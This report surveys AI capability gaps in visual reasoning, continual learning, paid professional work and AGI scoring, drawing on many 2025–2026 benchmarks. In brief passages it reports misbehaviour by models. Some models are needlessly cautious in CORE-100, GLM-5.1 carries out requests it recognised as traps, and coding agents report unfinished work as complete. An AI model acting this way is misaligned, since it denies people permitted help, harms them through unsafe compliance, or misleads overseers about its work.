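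Chen and colleagues think models lose detail when they turn a picture into something like a verbal description. A curve that turns slightly more sharply than its neighbour is easy to see but hard to put into words. They also tested image generators, which could draw their answers, on 280 of the puzzles. The best one solved 18.3%, and none solved a maze. Drawing the answer is therefore not enough by itself, though other weaknesses in image generators may hide any benefit.

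To separate the two causes more directly, researchers could give the same model each puzzle once as a picture and once as a list of exact coordinates. If it solved the maze from coordinates but not from the picture, it would have failed because it misread the picture.

### Why easy tasks go wrong

Models may make these everyday errors because they rely on patterns that are common in text. People usually recommend walking when a place is 50 metres away, and few texts discuss the exceptions. The distance experiment supports this explanation for models that answer immediately, which show the same preference for walking whether the destination is a coffee shop or a car wash. The explanation accounts for less of the excessive caution in CORE-100, where models often chose the more inconvenient option although the obvious one was fine.

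Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that models lack something deeper, because people learn by acting in the world while a language model learns by predicting text. This explanation fits the picture puzzles quite well, since infants track moving objects long before they can speak, but it fits the car-wash question less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work out that the car needed to be at the car wash once it had to state the goal, and Claude Opus 4.6 handled similar questions without any physical experience.

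A third explanation, from Mineault and colleagues, is that progress is slow wherever training data and tests are scarce. People rarely write down that a car must be present to be washed, or describe how they noticed that a plan was failing. If this is right, progress in other areas won't necessarily help with these tasks. When the French company Mistral replaced its default model in spring 2026, Horrocks found that the number of modes that correctly answered the car-wash question fell from two out of three to none. Mazes and block-counting puzzles have checkable answers, so developers could train for them as they do for code. Noticing an unstated requirement is harder to train for, because someone must first think of the requirement and write a question that depends on it.

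## Learning from experience and remembering it

A new employee who overlooks an unstated requirement usually needs to be told only once. A language model in everyday use doesn't retain a correction like this, because its weights stay the same after training ends. Anything it picks up from a user is in its context, the text it can read while it writes, and is lost with that text unless other software saves it. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in one 2025 assessment because it lacks continual learning, the lasting acquisition of knowledge or skill from experience after the main training.

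Companies have practical reasons not to change a model's weights. The same copy of the model serves many customers, so training it on one firm's correction would change how it behaves for everyone else. Training also costs money, and a bad correction could make the model worse.

### A correction on Monday

Suppose an assistant drafts an email on Monday telling a client that a delivery will be late. The manager stops it and explains that the firm always phones clients first with bad news, a rule nobody has written down. On Friday, another employee asks the assistant to send a different client a monthly report, which shows that the project is over budget. The assistant should suggest a phone call first, even though this employee didn't mention the rule.

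For that to happen, the correction has to be kept after Monday's session in a form that fits the new case. "Remove the sentence about the late delivery" is too narrow, and "Never put bad news in writing" is too broad because the firm does write to clients after the call. The rule then has to be in the model's context on Friday, even though the request doesn't mention phones or deliveries. The model also has to recognise an overspend as bad news and hold back a report it was told to send. Recognising the problem may not be enough, since GLM-5.1 often noticed the traps in SaliTrap and carried out the request anyway.

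### Ways to carry the correction over

The simplest method is to keep the whole conversation in the context. The model can then read the manager's exact words and the email that prompted them. But space is limited, and a longer context takes more computation to process. If the assistant's work produced 50,000 tokens a day, it would fill a one-million-token context in 20 working days.

Written notes take much less space. The model writes short entries in a file, and the harness adds them to the context of later sessions. Employees can also read and correct the file. However, the model has to predict what later sessions will need, and anything it leaves out is lost.

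With retrieval, the harness stores the full record outside the context and searches it for passages that resemble the current request. This keeps the exact wording of far more text than the context can hold, but the search can miss relevant passages. A request to send a monthly report might bring up last month's report but not a relevant rule stated in an exchange about a late delivery, and nothing in the context would prompt the model to search for that rule.

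Compaction, which condenses a long record into a summary, usually keeps the state of the work but may drop the reasons for it. The podcast host Patel (2025) complained that Claude Code would often undo a hard-won optimisation after compaction because the summary left out why he and the model had made it. Similarly, a summary of Monday's session might record only that the manager rejected the email and omit the reason.

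The last option is to train the model further on the correction. The rule would then take up no context, and the model would not have to look it up later. But one correction is very little to train on, and the model may learn the wrong lesson or lose other skills. The update is also harder to inspect or undo than a line in a file.

### Learning rules from a document

Even if the rule is in the context on Friday, the model still has to apply it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *CL-bench* with 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional product. Experts invented or altered the material, or chose obscure sources, so that models could not rely on their training. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

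The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual required, along with the drone's number and destination. This resembles the Friday problem, because the user hadn't asked for the airspace request and the model had to recognize that the rule applied.

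The low scores partly reflect strict marking, since an answer had to meet every criterion and tasks averaged 16.6 criteria. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only about 25% of such tasks. Dou and colleagues did not test people, so the scores can't be compared with human performance. All ten models date from 2025.

In its failed answers, GPT-5.1 ignored something in the text 55% of the time and misapplied something 62% of the time, sometimes doing both. Models also did worse as the input grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was over 20 percentage points lower with the longest inputs than with the shortest. A model can therefore fail to use an earlier correction even when it is still in the context.

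Most of CL-bench is also easier than the firm's rule in that the requirements are usually stated explicitly. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 71.6% of the requirements it examined to explicit statements in the task or its text. Models solved only about 12% of the tasks that required them to infer laws from data or work inside a simulation. The same paper found that twelve existing methods added little to giving the model the full text. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends this kind of test to images and separates finding the evidence from applying it and from learning new knowledge.

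### Improving over a series of tasks

A system that learns on the job should do better on its fortieth task than it would have done without the first 39. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running each system twice, once keeping its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every task. In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent price formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

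The score is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward from a fresh start) / (maximum reward − reward from a fresh start)

If a system averages 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, gaining 25.4% when it kept the full conversation but 18.2% when it relied on its own notes. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. A gain of 25% is better than it sounds, because even an ideal learner would need some queries to explore the database before it could save any. Scores from human analysts on the same questions would make the figure easier to judge.

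Compaction did no visible harm in this test, though it may seldom have been needed. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 compacts long records, yet its average gain of 0.241 matched that of keeping the full conversation. More worryingly, agents held on to early mistaken beliefs after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong. An assistant with this weakness that misunderstood the rule about phone calls might keep misapplying it however often the manager objected.

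*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These figures do not show whether experience helped, because an agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would clear about 46% of the levels and finish 24% of the tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) is better suited to testing this, because agents do 100 related tasks in sequence, saving and revising skills as they go, and also do the tasks independently for comparison.

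### Games with hidden rules

The best comparison with people comes from Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that are either new or contrary to ordinary expectations. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Each agent played a game five or ten times in a row with its weights fixed. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game.

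| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

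Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students reached higher scores than any agent. But they picked those students after the games, by their best scores, from more than 20 players each time. The three strongest agents in the table beat the average of the best five students, who were roughly the top fifth, so the typical student presumably did worse than these agents.

The students were still better than the agents at recovering from a poor attempt. The best three students set a new personal record on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. These students also varied their actions more. In a game about making gems, Claude Opus 5 concluded after several failures that the more valuable gems were impossible to make and kept repeating the recipes it already had.

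In half of the games, the characters or layout change between attempts while the rule stays the same, similar to the move from Monday to Friday. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per attempt in these games, compared with 4.1 when nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by only 2.2, compared with 4.9. In one office game, Opus 5 applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences again. Some agents remembered only which position on a menu had worked and chose it again after the menu had changed, like an assistant that remembers Monday's correction as "delete the second sentence."

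The experiment also compared ways of storing experience. Kimi K3 did better overall with complete records of earlier attempts than with summaries or lists of lessons. With Claude Opus 5, however, two methods that process the records scored slightly higher on average than the complete records. Summaries seem to be most harmful when they turn weak evidence into a firm rule. After one combination failed in the gem game, a method called EvoTest added an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

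### Putting new knowledge into the weights

Training a model on new material can erase older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Huan and colleagues' model, for example, became much worse at following instructions after it learned mathematics by imitation. Developers commonly guard against this by mixing older material into the new training, or by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, which they can remove if something goes wrong.

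Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether updating a model's weights could teach it about invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup. In their method, Synapse, another language model writes news articles, questions, and good and bad answers about the events, and the model is trained on these, according to Inc. Russia. Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 53.73% for an alternative method. Ordinary retrieval was sometimes better than the updated models at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. The scores don't measure whether a model kept its older skills, and the researchers have not tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

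Repeated updates are harder. SEAL, a 2025 method, has a model write its own training data and then train on it. In experiments, the model gradually forgot earlier material as it received new updates.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a model edited some of its own 27 billion weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another, as continual learning would require.

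### How much experience people and models need

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters no more than about 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 270,000 times as many words as the child encounters.

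This ratio overstates the difference in efficiency. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and far more science, law and programming than any child learns. Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. LeCun has estimated that about 10¹⁴ bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years, roughly as much as the text used to train a large model. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children still learn to speak, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of useful information.

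Evolution may also have prepared people to learn. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed this in a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He accepted that evolution could explain why people learn to see and move so easily, and perhaps why a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours. He doubted that it explains how people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He concluded that people may simply have a better way of learning. His argument is plausible but not conclusive, because mathematics could draw on older abilities such as spatial reasoning and language.

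Sutskever's main claim was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. He and Patel both expected a student who does well after 100 hours to have the better career. Some of the evidence on transfer supports him. For example, when Cheng and colleagues trained models to write programs, the models barely improved at predicting what programs would do.

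But this evidence concerns learning through training, which changes a model's weights. Models can learn much faster from text in their context. In Learn2Play Bench, leading agents learned unfamiliar rules in five or ten attempts, about as quickly as good human players, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person in most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Sutskever's claim now fits models in training better than models in use, although Sonnet 5's trouble with changed games suggests that it still applies to some models in use.

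### Whether context and notes are enough

Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning severely limits how useful models are. After more than a hundred hours of trying to use them for his podcast, he rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. A model often improved during a session as he rewrote its drafts, but it lost what it had learned about his preferences when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He still hired people for the work, and predicted that if AI progress stopped, fewer than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear.

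Others think existing tools can do much more. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, argued that the limits Patel met exist only for people who don't use the technology fully. Dou and colleagues see learning from context as an alternative to retraining, since it gives a model new expertise immediately without the risk of forgetting. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that fairly simple extra training would solve the podcast problems. He also thought that the main limit in most useful work was something other than learning on the job. In SWE-CoWork, Astra still failed many tests after it had received every requirement, which supports his second point.

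The 2026 results contradict the strongest version of Patel's argument. Much like the saxophone students, agents in Learn2Play Bench had only text from earlier attempts, and the best ones improved a great deal. But the rules of those games are easy to put into words. Patel's sense of a good clip and the way to hold a saxophone are much harder to write down, and none of these tests measures that kind of knowledge.

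The same results weaken the view that context and notes are enough. The best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, and agents kept mistaken beliefs even when shown the corrections. The tests are also short. Patel's standard was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences as well as a human editor would, and ten games or 40 database questions reveal little about whether a system could meet it.

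So a current assistant could probably follow the rule about phone calls on Friday if the harness put a clear note in its context. It would be less reliable if it had to work out the rule from several unexplained corrections or find it among months of records. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. Another commenter, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, gave the same odds for the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up its own research. In a December 2025 essay, Patel predicted that companies would release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

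## Professional work outside software

The video editor Patel wanted would need several abilities, such as following a conversation, judging which parts are interesting and operating editing software. Researchers need tests of paid work to see whether a model can combine such abilities to a standard somebody would pay for, and tests of single mental abilities to find out which one is missing when it fails.

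Most paid work also has no equivalent of a program's test suite. Two good legal memos may have no sentence in common, and no program can confirm that a logo suits a bakery. Detailed grading checklists help only partly. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found that work could satisfy every item on such a list and still fall short of professional standards. The main benchmarks of paid work therefore rely on human experts, who are slow and expensive.

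### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval, a test of professional tasks, in September 2025 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

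Experts score a model by reading the request and comparing the model's work with that of a professional in the same occupation as them, without being told which is which. They choose the better one or call it a tie, and each comparison takes over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess the source, because the work of OpenAI's models often contained em dashes and Grok's occasionally included its name.

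Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons on the 220 public tasks. This was close to parity, since a tie counts for both sides and two equally good professionals would therefore each score at least 50% against the other. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a leader in professional work but, as EconoTimes reported, gave no GDPval score for it. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Astra on GDPval tasks and found that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of turns measures efficiency, and the evaluator's version of the test ranks models against one another, so neither can show how Astra compares with professionals.

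Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Most of the rest were either usable but weaker than the professional's version or better than it. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of its work was unfit for use, including about 2% that was harmful or dangerously wrong.

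The lack of an automatic check greatly reduces how much time such a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a task takes if an expert reviews the model's attempt and does the work personally when the attempt isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and reviewing its work took 109 minutes. An expert working without AI took 404 minutes. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so if an expert redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. Although GPT-5 completes a task about 90 times as fast as an expert, using it this way makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

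A win rate of 74% would raise that to about 1.8 times, if the other figures stayed the same. If a program could also do the review instantly, the expert would be 3.7 times as fast. The formula understates the benefit because it assumes the expert can't reuse any of a rejected attempt, and overstates it because it leaves out the harm from dangerous mistakes that the review misses.

### The Remote Labor Index

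The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. Its 240 projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music and data analysis. On average, they took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $633. An agent receives the client's brief and input files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's.

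An agent's work passes if most evaluators judge that it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, while GPT-5 reached 1.7%. Mazeika and colleagues judged 45.6% of the agents' work poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete, and found corrupted files in 17.6%. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes.

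The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had 38 of 240 projects accepted (15.8%), compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The earlier best result was six projects. The update does not include GPT-6 Astra.

More time and better tools explain some of this rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software installed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after an earlier round of agents got more time and better software, so those changes alone don't explain the rise. Fable 5 also did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 with much the same tools, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 to cover its higher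 price.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. After calibration on older models, the judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice the scores people gave them, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A judge can miss flaws that it would see only by opening a file. In one project, a client asked for a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, malformed 3D model.

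### Why the two tests give different impressions

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Mostly existing freelance projects |
| Typical result | A document, spreadsheet or presentation | Animation, 3D models, designs or audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% |

The two tests differ mainly in the amount of work in a project and the kind of result it requires. Scoring explains little of the difference in results, because in both tests experts judge whether the model's work is at least as good as a professional's. Missing information doesn't explain it either, because GDPval tasks specify exactly what to produce and the Remote Labor Index supplies everything needed for the project.

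The kind of output required seems to matter more than the length of the task. In the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. A skilled musician can transcribe music quickly, but models still fail at it, while some digital art that takes a person hours takes a model minutes. In GDPval, however, win rates fell as tasks got longer. Length may matter among similar tasks, but it cannot account for most of the gap between 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

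Brand and Burnham stress that neither test represents a whole job. Real clients change their minds and answer questions, and offices have policies that aren't included with a request. A third test, APEX-Agents, puts tasks from banking, consulting and law among irrelevant files and unfinished projects. Each task takes a person about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%. The clutter may partly explain the low score, but the test's creators also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

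### Time horizons in other domains

The time horizons in the software section came almost entirely from programming and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same kind of curve to nine existing benchmarks, which covered areas including mathematics, science questions, video and the use of ordinary computer programs.

In July 2025, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics, science questions and software, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled much more slowly, about every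 20 months.

These estimates are rough. For many benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does in software. The method didn't fit some video benchmarks, because a model's success at answering questions about a video hardly depended on the video's length. The short horizon for computer use may also have reflected poor mouse control more than poor reasoning. OSWorld is one of the two computer-use tests, and its creators had attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

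In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a later page, METR still expects horizons across paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR compares models to a new hire or an outside contractor, so an eight-hour horizon means that a model can do what such a person does in eight hours. An employee who knows the company might need far less time for the same task.

### Finishing work on a computer

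Models have quickly become better at using computers since METR's study. Tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark take people about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a much harder successor, which researchers at XLANG Lab released in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's policy, match receipts in an inbox to payments in a bank account and find an employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence conflicts, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting.

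*RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, defines the test's two scores. Partial credit is the average score over all tasks, and full completion is the share of tasks with a perfect score.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Opus 4.8 earned an average of (54.8 − 20.6)/79.4 = 43% credit on the tasks it failed to complete. The same calculation gave about 60% for the leading models' unfinished work on the software benchmarks SWE-CoWork and Co-Design Bench. Benchmarks award credit differently, but unfinished computer work doesn't seem closer to completion than unfinished software. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported similar results for Alibaba's largest computer-use model, which fully completed 21.2% of tasks and earned 53.3% partial credit.

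Applying METR's assumed curve to these results gives a crude estimate of whether the gap with software has closed. A completion rate of 20.6% on tasks of about 96 minutes implies a 50% horizon of roughly 20 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's software tasks was at least 16 hours, or about 48 times as long. The two horizons come from different models, and the spread of task lengths makes the 20-minute figure uncertain, but the ratio is within METR's range from 2025. Computer use and software work seem to have improved at a similar pace, with little sign by June that computer use was catching up.

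That may have changed since. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave Astra a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, but doesn't say whether the scores include partial credit or count only fully completed tasks. If they include partial credit, Astra would be 18 points above Opus 4.8. If they count only full completion, Astra's score would be more than three times Opus 4.8's 20.6% and imply a horizon of about five hours. Neither new score can be reliably compared with the 20.6% until OpenAI's scoring is clear.

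*OSWorld 2.0* attributes the June failures mostly to agents forgetting stated requirements, missing messages that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked, and skipping the final check. Clicking and coding had little to do with them. Less than 7% of the agents' activity was recovering from mistakes and repairing them. These weaknesses were worst when agents had to find or keep track of information missing from the instructions.

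Coding skill helped agents with some of the tasks but could also lead them to miss requirements. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on programs, direct requests to services and file operations, and did well when a task's data had a clear structure. It did worse when a requirement appeared only on the screens a person would click through. Claude Opus 4.7, which divided its effort evenly between programs and the visible interface, found such requirements more reliably.

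### When an average hides the weak task

An average benchmark score can mislead a company even if every part of the test is accurate. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans (2026) argues that a benchmark reflects one mix of tasks while each organisation has its own. A system does worse in use than on the benchmark when the organisation relies most on the tasks the system handles worst.

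Suppose a system is 95% accurate at summarising documents, 95% at drafting letters and 50% at checking invoices. A benchmark that weights them equally reports (95 + 95 + 50)/3 = 80%. A firm that uses the system for invoices 80% of the time, and for each of the other tasks 10% of the time, gets

0.1 × 95% + 0.1 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%

The weights also affect which improvements are most useful to the firm. If a developer raises accuracy on invoices by ten points, the benchmark score rises by only 3.3 points, but accuracy across the firm's own work rises by eight. Gans therefore wants providers to report performance by type of task, so that customers can apply their own weights.

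GPT-5.2's scores on GDPval (71%) and the Remote Labor Index (2.5%) show how much the mix of work could matter. If those rates applied to office documents and multimedia projects respectively, an office with 90% documents and 10% multimedia would get acceptable work about 64% of the time, compared with about 9% for an animation studio with the opposite mix.

The calculation assumes that people keep giving the system the same work after they see the results. A firm would probably stop using it for invoices, which would make its accuracy look much better but leave people doing most of the work again. A high success rate on the tasks a firm delegates is therefore poor evidence that the system can do most of the firm's work.

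### Reasoning, context and tools

None of these studies measures how much of the gap with software comes from weaker reasoning. The best evidence that weaker reasoning is not the main cause comes from GDPval, where the same models that fail at animation do well-specified written work about as well as professionals. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also reports broad, gradual progress across more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of work. Results across so many occupations would be hard to explain if models could reason only about code.

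File formats and tools cause some of the failures. GPT-5 lost GDPval comparisons mainly because of formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its finished documents to images and inspect them, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Together with other changes to its setup, this raised its win rate by five percentage points. Freelance projects may also call for Photoshop or Fusion 360, which don't run on the Linux desktops the agents used. Better tools have not been enough. The 3D model of the bathroom was malformed even though GPT-5.5 had several 3D programs available.

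Multimedia work also requires a model to see what is wrong with a picture, and the children's puzzles showed that models are weak at this. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed to check and correct their work on architecture, games and websites, where checking requires looking at the result or interacting with it. Part of the reason is probably that training lacks automatic checks for such work.

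Missing context matters more in office work. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the tasks required. An experienced employee would already know much of this from previous jobs, whereas models still learn unreliably on the job.

The failures in OSWorld 2.0 come closest to showing a weakness in general reasoning, since an agent that forgets a requirement or never checks its result has the information and tools it needs but doesn't use them properly. But coding agents also overlooked requirements and reported unfinished work as complete. Poor reasoning of this kind helps explain why agents fail at broad jobs of every sort, but not why they do so much worse at animation than at programming.

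The gap between multimedia projects and software therefore probably comes mostly from perception, tools and scarce training feedback. In long office tasks, reasoning and missing context probably matter more. Researchers could test the explanation for multimedia by giving an agent a human assistant who operates the software exactly as instructed and describes what is on the screen. If the agent's animations became acceptable, the main obstacles were poor perception and clumsy use of tools. If they were still poor, the agent probably doesn't know what a good animation requires, or can't plan one.

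## Measuring the whole gap: cognitive profiles, single scores and expert judgement

When an agent produces a poor animation, the result doesn't show which ability it lacked. Some researchers therefore test mental abilities separately and report a cognitive profile, which gives one score per ability and compares the system with people. Others combine the scores into a single number, and some experts predict how many years the gap will take to close. These assessments of the gap differ widely, partly because they depend on choices about averaging, comparison groups and tools.

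### Ten domains from human psychology

Most modern intelligence tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human abilities. Psychologists built it from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who do well on a test of remembering digits also do well on a test of remembering words, both tests probably draw on one ability. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a path, at the bottom.

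*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) adapts this model to AI. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its proposed score covers ten domains, each worth ten points out of 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
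| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero for storage, which includes tests such as applying a user's corrections later without a reminder. The office assistant had to do this with its manager's rule about phone calls. In retrieval, GPT-5 earned four of the six points for producing ideas fluently but none of the four points available for avoiding made-up facts.

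Both models were released before 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed no score for a newer model.

Programming is not among the ten domains or the narrower abilities within them, because the score is meant to leave out specialised professional know-how. A model could therefore become a much better programmer without gaining a point. The total also reflects how much a system lacks, without credit for exceeding people elsewhere. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on research-level problems could not raise the total. Full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, which the ARC-AGI-3 results make plausible for Astra, would add only three points to GPT-5's score.

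A score of 100% requires mastery of every domain, and few educated adults would draw, remember music and do calculus equally well, so the missing 43 points also don't measure the distance to a typical graduate. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples instead of a fixed test, and they accept that different graders could reach different totals.

### How the averaging rule sets the size of the gap

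The total of 57% is an ordinary average, so full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in memory storage. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that mental abilities depend on one another, and that a system with no lasting memory is not general however well it does elsewhere.

The generalised mean lets a researcher choose how much a strong ability can make up for a weak one. For ten scores between 0 and 1, it is

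Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

An exponent of p = 1 gives the ordinary average. Raising p gives the stronger scores more weight relative to the weaker ones. At p = 0 the result is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The table shows the results for GPT-5's published scores and for the same scores with memory storage raised from zero to five out of ten.

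| Exponent | GPT-5 as published | With half marks for storage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 67% |
| 1 (ordinary average) | 57% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 59% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 57% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 53% |

GPT-5's overall score ranges from 0% to 65%, depending on the rule used to average its published scores. If it had received half marks for storage, the range would be only 53% to 67%, so most of the spread comes from that one score.

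The choice of averaging rule also changes which improvements raise the overall score. Five more points for speed would raise the ordinary average as much as five more for storage, but would not raise the geometric mean while storage remained at zero.

Fourati's own measure averages the generalised mean over all exponents from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure, but this makes little difference.

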